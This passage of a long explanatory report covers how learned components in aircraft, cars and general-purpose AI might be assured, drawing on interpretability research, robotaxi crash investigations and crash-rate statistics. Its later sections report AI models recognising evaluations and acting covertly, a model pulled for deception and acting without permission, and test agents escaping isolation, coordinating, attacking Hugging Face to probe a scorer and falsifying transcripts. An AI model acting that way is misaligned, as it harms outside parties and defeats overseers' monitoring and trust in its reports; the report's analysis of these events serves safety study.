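This approach comes closest to meeting the four demands. Anybody can rerun the calculation, so a reviewer doesn't have to trust the person who wrote the explanation. *Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 framework for judging interpretability research, treats such proofs as a test of explanations found by any other method. The same strategies worked on all 151 networks, which is good evidence of stability on this task. An unwanted function also can't hide in a part that nobody understands, because the proof assumes the worst case for that part. It can hide only in the cases that the proof leaves open. With a guarantee of 95.3%, that is still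 almost 800,000 lists, although the networks actually fail on far fewer.

Larger networks make this gap worse. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps and the explanation of each is off by at most 1 unit. If the errors are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 10 units or less. A proof has to assume 100 units unless somebody can show why the errors cancel. Gross and colleagues found that such errors could make a guarantee worthless even for their one-layer networks, and they suspect there is often no short explanation of why the errors cancel. They also needed a definition of the right answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for recognizing a pedestrian.

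### Circuits and dictionaries in language models

Most interpretability research concerns language models, in which a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers try to separate the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the language model's internal signals as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Ideally, each entry stands for one concept that a person can name.

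Anthropic's circuit tracing work in 2025 used a related kind of dictionary to draw graphs of how such entries influence one another as the model produces an answer. The method worked on commercial models and for a variety of behaviours. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) name two limitations in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. The graphs don't fully explain why the model attends to some words rather than others, and the general connections between entries are too noisy to interpret clearly, so researchers need a separate graph for each prompt. For a safety engineer, each graph resembles a debugger's record of one run of a program. It can help find the cause of a known failure, but it doesn't list everything the program can do.

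A more basic problem with the dictionaries is that their entries can often be split further, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) showed in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. An entry for "Einstein", for example, broke down into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Two assessors with dictionaries of different sizes would therefore trace the same requirement to different parts, and neither would be wrong. Two programmers might also divide the same task differently, but each program actually runs in the pieces its author chose.

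Practical tests have also been disappointing. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used in training. Linear probes are simple weighted sums of a network's internal signals, trained to recognise one concept. Because of this and similar work, the team gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

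This result alone is weak evidence about traceability. A probe can find only a concept that somebody has already named, so it can't reveal a function nobody asked for, whereas a dictionary might. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides more relevant evidence because it also covers the search for accidental patterns and poor training data. Sparse autoencoders seemed promising for these tasks at first, but simple methods did about as well. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how this happened repeatedly, with improvements disappearing once the researchers found a strong method for comparison.

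### Networks trained to be readable

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead made the network itself easier to read. They forced most weights to be zero during training, leaving as few as one in a thousand nonzero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. They trained these networks on Python code and examined 20 simple tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. On average, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of ordinary networks with the same overall performance.

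The quotation-mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention step carries this information to the end of the text. Gao and colleagues fixed the rest of the network at its average values to check that the circuit was enough for the task, and removed the circuit to check that the network needed it. This is close to what a reviewer of conventional code would want. But the main parts of the circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and an upward trace would also have to explain the 32 that this task doesn't use. The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied in detail, and had chosen those circuits because they looked simple.

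Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to explain weights one at a time without choosing a task first. Their program sets a weight to zero and records where the network's predictions change. A language model then writes a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after verbs of speaking". To test the rule on new text, the program restores the weight only where the rule applies. The explanation counts if this recovers at least 75% of the lost performance, restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most 25%, and the rule applies to at most half of the text.

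They tested a sample of the nonzero weights in four networks, and counted an explanation only if it held up reliably on ten separate pieces of text:

| Network | Weights with a reliable explanation |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and other people can rerun the test. Many of the unexplained weights have very little effect, so the 15% understates how much of the network's behaviour has an explanation. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse networks, about a quarter have an explanation. But a reviewer would not accept a program in which most of the important lines had no known purpose. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, and a trace must include what the weight contributes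 as well.

The other obstacle is computation. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse networks take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary ones of similar ability. If the same ratio applied to the running time of an obstacle detector that takes one millisecond per image, its sparse version would take 0.1 to 1 second. That increase might be acceptable for the smallest networks in aviation. For larger models, Gao and colleagues have begun to train a sparse network alongside an ordinary one as a readable stand-in, but they call the results preliminary.

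None of these methods has a documented role comparable to that of testing in a certification project. The published account of Collins's cruise-level adviser doesn't mention an explanation of the weights, and the FAA didn't need one at level D.

### Is an internal trace needed at all?

Some engineers would answer that researchers are trying to solve the wrong problem. Traceability is a way to show that software does what it should and nothing harmful. If a proof or a large test shows this for the whole component, it shouldn't matter whether anybody can explain the parts. Engineers already accept data tables that nobody reads line by line, and the compressed ACAS Xu tables are no easier to read than a network.

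This view has practical support. *Define and Verify AI Constituent Requirements for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*, a tutorial from the engineering software company MathWorks, shows users how to write requirements for collision-avoidance networks, link them to one another and verify them. For images, *RBT4DNN* (2025) describes requirements in terms of features that people recognise, so testers can check parts of the intended behaviour even though nobody can define all of it. In both cases, engineers can link each requirement to tests or proofs of the network, as they would for ordinary software, but they don't link it to the weights.

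This is a good argument when the requirements determine the right output for every input. Engineers who compare a compressed table with the original at every point have done the upward check, because they will find any entry that nobody asked for. The same could work for a small network that replaces a slow algorithm, at least at the points they compare.

The requirements for an obstacle detector cover only part of what the network does. Suppose the network has learned to report nothing when a certain yellow sticker is in view, and the sticker appears in one frame in a million. A test on 18,400 independent images, enough to limit the uncertainty in the error rate to one percentage point, has less than a 2% chance of including the sticker, and any effect on the measured miss rate would be too small to notice. But at ten frames a second, the detector would encounter the sticker about once every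 28 hours of operation.

In a conventional program, the same function would need a line of code such as "if there is a yellow sticker, report nothing". A reviewer could find this line however rare the sticker was, because no requirement would lead to it and structural coverage would show that no test had reached it. This ability is the main thing that makers lose when they replace code with a network. Traceability isn't perfect even in ordinary code, since a wrong formula in a line that has a proper requirement can cause an unwanted effect, but it lets reviewers search for an unwanted function regardless of how often that function acts.

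Proofs help only with unwanted functions that somebody has thought of. *VPN* (Sun, Usman and colleagues) applies formal verification to poisoning, in which an attacker manipulates the training data so that the network misbehaves when its input contains a particular pattern. Engineers have to describe the kind of pattern they fear before they can state what the solver should prove. Sun's team and Gross's team both note that earlier verification of networks has mostly dealt with small changes to individual inputs, so proofs about a component's behaviour as a whole are still rare.

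One of OpenAI's circuits determines whether a network closes a Python list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is inside another list. Gao and colleagues found that the network detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the text so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause the network to close a nested list with only one bracket. The network failed in this way when they tested longer lists, and so did ordinary networks of similar ability. An assessor could use an explanation like this to choose tests that no requirement suggests, even if it covers only a small part of the network. But failing to find such a fault would be weak evidence that none exists as long as most of the network remains unexplained.

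## What do road accidents and fleet records show?

Engineers can't yet list the faults that remain in a trained network, but accidents reveal some of them. Self-driving cars have produced the best-documented accidents involving learned components. They have also driven enough miles for researchers to compare their crash rates with human drivers'. Those comparisons might provide the failure rate that evidence from development can't.

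### Tempe, 2018

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators reconstructed the software's behaviour in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. Over the next few seconds, the system switched its label for her several times between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle, but never classified her as a pedestrian.

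The software's design made these label changes dangerous. It discarded an object's earlier positions whenever the label changed, so it kept treating her as a new object that was standing still. When a label lasted long enough for the software to predict her path, it assumed that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its own lane. It could account for people crossing away from a crosswalk only if it consistently recognised them as pedestrians and could extrapolate from their speed.

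The software placed her fully in the car's path 1.2 seconds before the impact. A third decision then delayed the braking. If preventing a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s², the system waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms might cause needless violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The system sounded an alert and started to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

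The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of what the delay and the braking limit cost. The car was about 22 metres away and moving at 19.3 metres per second, and police found that it could decelerate at about 9 m/s² on that road. If it had braked fully after 0.3 seconds, in which it would have covered 5.8 metres, its speed at impact would have been about

$$\sqrt{19.3^2 - 2 \times 9 \times (22.3 - 5.8)} \approx 8.7\ \text{m/s},$$

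or 19 mph.

Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision. Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

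Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. It had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and supervisors rarely checked the videos from inside the cars. The operator was streaming a video on her phone, and the NTSB names her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing cause. Uber trained operators to expect pedestrians crossing in the middle of a block, so the company knew about a hazard that its software didn't allow for.

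The unstable labels probably came from a trained model, but engineers could have asked in an ordinary hazard analysis what the car does when a label changes. Most of Uber's later changes were conventional too. The software now keeps an object's history, allows for people crossing anywhere and brakes without the delay. Volvo's system also stays on. Uber simulated the crash with newer software, which recognised the woman 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The simulation doesn't show which change mattered most, because both recognition and the rules had improved.

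### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later it moved off again to pull over, dragging her 20 feet. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) pieced together the sequence from two reports that Cruise had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent.

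Before the collision, a trained model correctly predicted that the pedestrian would leave the car's lane in time. But the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was still in the lane, although California law requires drivers to slow down for people in crosswalks. The unsafe choice was to let the car speed up because of that prediction.

Exponent concluded that the car had correctly tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan up to this point, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Almost two seconds before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but the software did not consider that other road users might collide. It lost track of her after the Nissan hit her. She entered the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before that car hit her. By Exponent's calculation,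 braking when she entered the lane would have avoided contact, but the car didn't send a braking command until half a second later.

The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over, as programmed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reported that the car also had its own position wrong and did not detect that it was already in the kerbside lane. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never tracked them. The car stopped because a wheel was slipping. Koopman notes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

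Exponent identified no hardware or software failure, so Koopman cites the crash as an example of the functional insufficiencies that ISO 21448 covers. Yet the dragging would not have happened if the car had followed a simple rule to stay still after hitting something that may be a person until somebody had looked. Remote assistance staff were connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. Koopman writes in his second paper, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), that waiting for their confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. He suggests that criticism of Cruise cars for blocking traffic may have encouraged the company to make them clear the road quickly. If so, a fallback that reduced the hazard of blocked traffic created a worse hazard.

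The report that Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator describes poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. Before the company's first meetings with officials, more than 100 employees knew that a Cruise car had dragged a pedestrian, but staff played a video, sometimes over a faulty connection, instead of explaining what had happened. California suspended Cruise's permits, and Cruise recalled 950 cars. The report leaves out the safety of the cars and the company's safety processes. Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that wrote the report, had Cruise and GM as clients, and that the report barely covers GM's part. The public record therefore doesn't show how engineers decided that a car could move by itself after a collision.

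### Waymo's recalls

Accidents involving Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-car company, have been less serious, but the company has had several recalls. For a driverless fleet, a recall usually means a software update and a formal notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

In May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix hit a wooden utility pole at low speed while pulling over in an alley. According to the recall notice, which covered 672 cars, the software had given the pole a low "damage score", and the map showed no hard edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo corrected both. The low score looks like the kind of perception error a trained model makes, but a programmed rule against driving into any solid object, whatever its score, would also have prevented the collision.

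In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they might drive past stopped school buses with their red lights flashing. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted at least 19 such cases and said that some happened after Waymo had updated the software to prevent them. The NTSB opened an investigation in January 2026. The recall doesn't establish publicly whether the cars failed to recognise the signals or recognised them and responded wrongly. Traffic law says when a driver has to stop, so the requirement is as clear as any in conventional software. Recognising a stop arm half hidden behind the bus is harder, and nobody has a complete specification for it.

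The table below roughly divides the causes. Companies rarely publish which modules they trained and which they programmed, so the first two columns involve some inference.

| Case | Learned part | Programmed logic | Map or position | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Labels kept changing | Discarded history, delayed braking | No reported role | No safety department, one distracted operator |
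| Cruise, 2023 | Lost track of the pedestrian | Moved off after a collision | Car misjudged its lane | Allowed movement before remote staff could respond |
| Waymo, utility pole | Probably the low damage score | Let the car drive at a low-scoring object | Missing road edge | Had not caught the gap in the map |
| Waymo, school buses | Possibly missed the signals | Possibly a wrong response | No reported role | First update apparently did not end the cases |

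These cases support keeping established safety engineering for the system as a whole. Nobody needed to explain a network's weights to see that the Uber car should have kept a pedestrian's history or that the Cruise car should have stayed still. But such rules are much easier to write after an accident than before one. They also help only when the software has detected something. If the sensors and networks had reported nothing in Tempe, better handling of labels would not have made the car brake. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether established methods can show that a detector misses few enough people.

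### How many miles are enough?

Cruise's chief executive called the San Francisco accident an "extremely rare event" and pointed to the company's overall safety record. It was the first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. By the formula for failure-free testing, five million miles without such an injury show with 95% confidence only that they happen less than once in about 1.7 million miles.

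Deaths are rarer still. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated in *Driving to Safety* how far self-driving cars would have to drive to prove themselves. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it was no worse. To estimate its death rate to within 20%, it would have to record about 96 deaths, since the uncertainty in a count shrinks with its square root:

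$$\left(\frac{1.96}{0.2}\right)^2 \approx 96, \qquad \frac{96}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 8.8\ \text{billion miles}.$$

Kalra and Paddock imagined 100 test cars driving day and night at 25 mph. The cars would take about 12 years to cover the first distance and 400 years to cover the second. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test driving alone.

One company has since reached the scale at which the first figure matters. Waymo reports 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and says it now drives over 4 million miles a week. At that pace 275 million miles take about 16 months, though 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. Crashes that cause injuries are far more common than deaths, so comparisons of those are already possible:

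| Analysis | Driverless miles | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's researchers | 56.7 million | 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer with pedestrians |
| IIHS, July 2026 | about 50 million, 2021–2024 | 68% fewer crashes that people would report to the police, 81% fewer with injuries |
| Waymo | about 170 million | 92% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, 82% fewer with any injury |
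| Waymo | 220.6 million, to March 2026 | 82% fewer crashes with any injury |

The first row comes from a paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues and from the summary in eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*. The paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, derives its human figures from crash databases. For the last row, the newsletter EVwire relayed a count of 707 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, including 45 fewer with serious injuries or worse. With an 82% reduction, that implies roughly 155 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 860.

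The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which car insurers fund, made the most useful check. Its study, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), used the reports that companies have to send to NHTSA. These are hard to compare with human records, because people leave about half of all crashes unreported while companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then judged case by case whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes, 22% met that standard. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, compared with an estimated 200 or so for human drivers over the same distance. Allowing for chance in a count of 64, the reduction is roughly 59% to 75%.

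This result depends on judgement about each crash, but it has the same direction as Waymo's own analyses and, for injuries, almost exactly the same size. The data are less independent than the analysis because Waymo supplies both the crash reports and the mileage. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for the others.

### What the comparison leaves out

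A crash rate covers only harm from crashes, so a car that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to it. The Verge Today makes the same criticism about cars that block intersections or emergency vehicles, and mentions a Waymo car that reportedly delayed an ambulance for about two minutes during a mass shooting in Austin.

The results also depend on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets in the areas where it operates, which is fairer than using a national average. But the company chooses the method itself. According to its release notes (Waymo, 2025), it updates its methods as well as its data, so anyone comparing two releases has to check whether a change in the result comes from the driving or the calculation. Waymo publishes its data for other researchers to analyse and keeps the earlier versions available.

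Results also differ by city. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix and 35% below in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% above, though the sample was small. A good record in one city is therefore weak evidence about another, where the streets, weather and drivers may expose different gaps in the training data.

Deaths are the hardest outcome to compare. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about 2.4 deaths in 220.6 million miles, which is too few for a reliable comparison whatever Waymo's own count. The sharp drop in serious injuries suggests fewer deaths too, assuming that a driverless car's crashes are fatal about as often as a human's. That assumption may not hold for a network that rarely errs but fails completely when it does.

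### Why airliners can't do the same

Cars can build up this evidence because human drivers kill people often enough to set a measurable standard. One death per 100 million miles, at an average of 25 mph, is one in 4 million hours of driving:

$$\frac{25}{10^{8}} = 2.5 \times 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}.$$

The target for a catastrophic failure on a large passenger aircraft is $10^{-9}$ per hour, which is 250 times stricter and applies to each such failure separately. Confirming that a network meets it requires 3 billion failure-free hours. If 5,000 airliners carried the same network and each flew 3,000 hours a year, that would take 200 years. The airliners would be carrying passengers throughout, before anyone knew whether the network met the target.

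Engineers could still collect useful evidence about a learned component in an airliner if its failures had only minor effects, or if it ran in the background while conventional equipment controlled the aircraft. With the component running in the background, they could count its disagreements with that equipment, which might expose a bad network quickly. They still could not demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion this way, because the required number of hours stays the same.

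### What a software update does to the record

All these calculations assume that the system stays the same, but Waymo's 220.6 million miles cover many versions of its software. Strictly, each new version starts with no miles of its own. How much this matters depends on how common the harm is. Suppose Waymo released a new version every four weeks, so that each drove about 16 million miles. At the rates above, each version would have about 11 injury crashes, compared with 62 for human drivers over the same distance. An update that doubled injury crashes to 22 would probably be noticeable within the four weeks. An update that made deaths five times as frequent probably would not, because even human drivers would have only 0.17 deaths over that distance.

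Updates also make the past record of conventional software weaker evidence about the new version, but after an ordinary repair that record still largely applies to the unchanged code. Retraining, however, may change any part of a network. Developers can rerun old scenarios in simulation to carry over some confidence from one version to the next, but only for the kinds of situation those scenarios include.

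## Does the answer change for general-purpose models?

Every component discussed so far has a narrow job. The taxi-sign detector finds one kind of sign, its makers can state the airports and weather in which it has to work, and it processes a test image exactly as it would a real one. A general-purpose model is a large network, usually a language model, that a developer trains on a wide range of material and offers for almost any task. An agent is a general-purpose model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a programming environment, so that it can work through a task in many steps. These systems have no fixed function and no stated operating domain, and their behaviour may change when a situation looks like a test.

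### No fixed function, no stated domain

In aviation, a function's assurance level depends largely on the worst effect of its failure. The developer of a general-purpose model can't determine that effect because it depends on what each customer does with the model. A wrong word in a birthday message is harmless, but a wrong number could kill a patient if a nurse uses the same model to convert a drug dose. If the developer graded the model by its worst possible use, it would need the highest level, for which the aviation committee has no guidance even for narrow networks. A level based on typical use would be too low for uses like the dose conversion.

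Test statistics are also less reliable for general-purpose models, because they predict performance only if the test examples resemble the inputs in service. A carmaker can at least list the kinds of weather and road its cars will encounter. What people type into a language model depends on what they have discovered it can do, and some people look for inputs that defeat its restrictions. A random test could easily miss such an input, as it could miss the yellow sticker that blinds an obstacle detector. But whoever finds the input can publish it, and thousands of people may use it the next day.

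Unlike a taxi-sign network, an agent can also change the conditions in which it operates. It can install a program or obtain a password and then carry on in a setting its developers never described. It can leave notes that other runs of the same model read later, so a frozen model's behaviour can change even though its weights don't.

### When the model recognises the test

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly withholding information. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often wrote in its reasoning that the situation looked like an evaluation. When the researchers edited that reasoning to treat the situation as real, covert actions became more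 frequent, so they couldn't rule out that part of the improvement came from the model recognising the tests. Remarks about being evaluated had also become more frequent during an earlier training run that didn't target covert behaviour.

The effect on test evidence can be large. Suppose that evaluators run $n = 3{,}000$ tests and see no harmful action. By the formula for failure-free testing, the rate of harmful actions is below one in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Now suppose that the model recognises a share $r = 0.9$ of the tests and never does harm in those. Only 300 tests then provide evidence about real use, and the limit becomes

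$$p < \frac{3}{n(1-r)} = \frac{3}{3000 \times 0.1} = 1\%.$$

The evaluators don't know $r$, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. More tests of the same kind would not help if the model recognised all of them.

Conventional software has behaved differently under test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and fully limit exhaust gases only during them. But engineers wrote that function, and investigators could look for it in the code. With a language model, evaluators have to infer any such function from its behaviour and written reasoning.

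If recognising a test only ever improves a model's behaviour, it makes good results less reliable but not bad ones. OpenAI's internal tests produced a bad result in September 2026. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems said that the planned GPT-6.1 Astra model showed more deception than its predecessor and would press ahead with tasks without asking for permission. OpenAI cancelled the release.

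### One assessment for each use

The best argument that general-purpose models fit existing software engineering is that each use can be assessed separately. Heidy Khlaaf made it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security company Trail of Bits in March 2023. Aviation authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf holds that the risk of general models has been "intractable" to evaluate because they lack a defined operating domain, and therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use. The domain would cover the application, the people involved, how data enter and leave, groups who might suffer discrimination, and the assets at risk.

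Suppose an airline uses a language model to summarise maintenance notes. Only mechanics use it, its input comes from one database, and it can do nothing but display text. An obvious hazard is a summary that omits a defect. The airline could link each sentence of the summary to the original note and require the mechanic to sign off the original, so an ordinary hazard analysis would work quite well.

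Khlaaf also objects to equating safety with alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue human goals. A goal is a requirement, and safety engineers ask what harm a system could do even while meeting its requirements. But Khlaaf concedes that static analysis, formal verification and comprehensive testing do not carry over to trained models, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Like most of the arguments about narrow networks, Khlaaf's position therefore keeps established practice for the system as a whole but leaves a gap in how to verify the learned component.

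In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University extend the case for continuity to AI's effects on society. They expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, because organisations need time to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from unforeseen harm, over policies that try to stop the technology from spreading. They also point to conventional safeguards, such as monitoring, fail-safe designs and giving a system only the access it needs.

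This argument is most convincing for products. An airline can refuse to buy a model, or buy it and not connect it to any of its systems. It is less convincing for harm a model can do on its developer's own computers, before any customer can take precautions. The argument also depends on harm being recoverable, and people who disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor often do so because they expect some harm to be permanent.

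### A proof about a modelled world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) goes much further than established practice by proposing AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Such a guarantee depends on three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model can be incomplete, but it must cover every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err toward overestimating the danger.

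This method is familiar for narrow systems. When Bak and Tran analysed the ACAS Xu networks, the equations of motion served as the world model, "no near collision" as the specification and their backward search as the verifier. Extending the method to systems with open-ended tasks is new.

The specification is the hardest part to supply. Take an agent that answers a company's email. Engineers can write "never send a file outside the company without approval", and a simple program can enforce it. They can't write a complete rule for "never mislead a customer", just as nobody can write a complete definition of a pedestrian. A guarantee is therefore worth only as much as its assumptions:

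$$P(\text{harm}) \le \varepsilon + P(\text{world model wrong}) + P(\text{specification permits the harm})$$

Suppose the verifier proves a limit of $\varepsilon = 10^{-9}$ and each of the other two probabilities is one in 1,000. The total is about one in 500, and a better proof would hardly change it. A written world model has the advantage over a test score of showing reviewers where to look for mistakes, but it doesn't supply the missing rule about misleading customers. Researchers on both sides of the dispute are sceptical of such guarantees. In 2024 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, called a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible".

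### Guards and recovery

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, also consider such guarantees "speculative". They distinguish three ways to make a system dependable. Engineers can avoid faults by understanding the design thoroughly, tolerate faults by detecting and correcting errors before they do harm, or ensure the system can recover after a failure. Because Bloomfield and Rushby treat trained models as untrusted black boxes, they rely mostly on guards instead of fault avoidance, and give recovery a larger role for general-purpose models.

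Bloomfield and Rushby note that engineers developed very similar methods years ago for commercial software and for "software of uncertain pedigree", whose development they couldn't examine. This supports the view that learned components fit existing software engineering, because a company that puts a purchased language model into a critical system faces much the same problem. However, fault tolerance requires a clear definition of an error. A guard can block every connection that isn't on a list, but it needs another model to recognise misleading advice. Bloomfield and Rushby accept guards that use AI, provided that a simpler guard checks each one and the last guard in the chain is conventional software.

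They trust recovery less than Narayanan and Kapoor do, and say it does not directly apply to systems that are too important to fail. Recovery techniques could still give early warning in those systems, for example by detecting near misses.

### Agents that left their test environment

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on difficult cybersecurity tasks in an environment designed to cut them off from the internet. Agents got out, and some broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, examined the records at OpenAI for six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages, and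 about 700 of them joined the attack. METR had to use AI tools that it calls often unreliable to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, so its finer distinctions are less certain than these counts.

Much of what went wrong was ordinary engineering and management. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists several faults:

- OpenAI had not applied the safeguards that protect its customers to these tests, nor the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.
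- One of its teams had seen an agent use the improvised message channel, and instances of forbidden internet access, in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant this was.
- No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and the agents rarely gave up. These tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed with one another.

A safety engineer would recognise a protection left off during a test, a near miss that nobody passed on, and a procedure without a safe way to stop. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that the normal customer settings reduced the tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made both estimates itself, after it knew what to look for.

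The agents' behaviour is harder to fit into established practice. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. They could already produce the answers to their tasks, but in their written reasoning they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. Some noted that the attack was outside their task but continued, while others refused to take part. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

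OpenAI had foreseen the hazard itself, since it built the isolation to prevent outside access. What an analyst would hardly have listed is the cause, in which hundreds of separate test runs pool their work to learn how somebody is grading them. A random hardware fault does not look for a gap in the protection. Suppose that each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a way out. If they are truly isolated, about one gets out on average. The chance that at least one does is

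$$1 - 0.999^{1200} \approx 70\%,$$

and if that agent can tell the others, all 1,200 may follow. The runs are then no longer independent, which the formula for failure-free testing requires. Any proof about the test environment would have run into the same problem, because the agents exploited flaws in a supporting service that OpenAI had not known about. Its world model would have been wrong.

Better hazard analysis would still have helped, and OpenAI's fixes were mostly conventional. The company now isolates test environments more strictly and requires monitoring for all training and testing of its strongest models with tools. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This resembles the fallback rule of a run-time monitor, except that a learned component makes the first judgement.

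There were other incidents. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes limited internal use of a model for long tasks, which revealed failures that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests, much as carmakers do under ISO 21448. In September a research model briefly reached the internet through a misconfiguration, according to Singh's Reuters report *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models and resumed on 1 October. Later that month METR and Redwood reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems.

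METR has documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR asks the companies to log such incidents and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious, as aviation has done with accidents for decades. It also asks which motives drove the behaviour and how training produced them, which accident investigators never had to ask about a conventional autopilot.

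### Safety cases before training continues

Researchers had proposed safety cases for the most capable models before these incidents. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four kinds of argument: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, control measures would stop it, it could do harm but can be trusted not to, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. Inability is the easiest to support with tests, but that argument fails once a model can break into other companies' computers. Developers then have to argue from control or trustworthiness.

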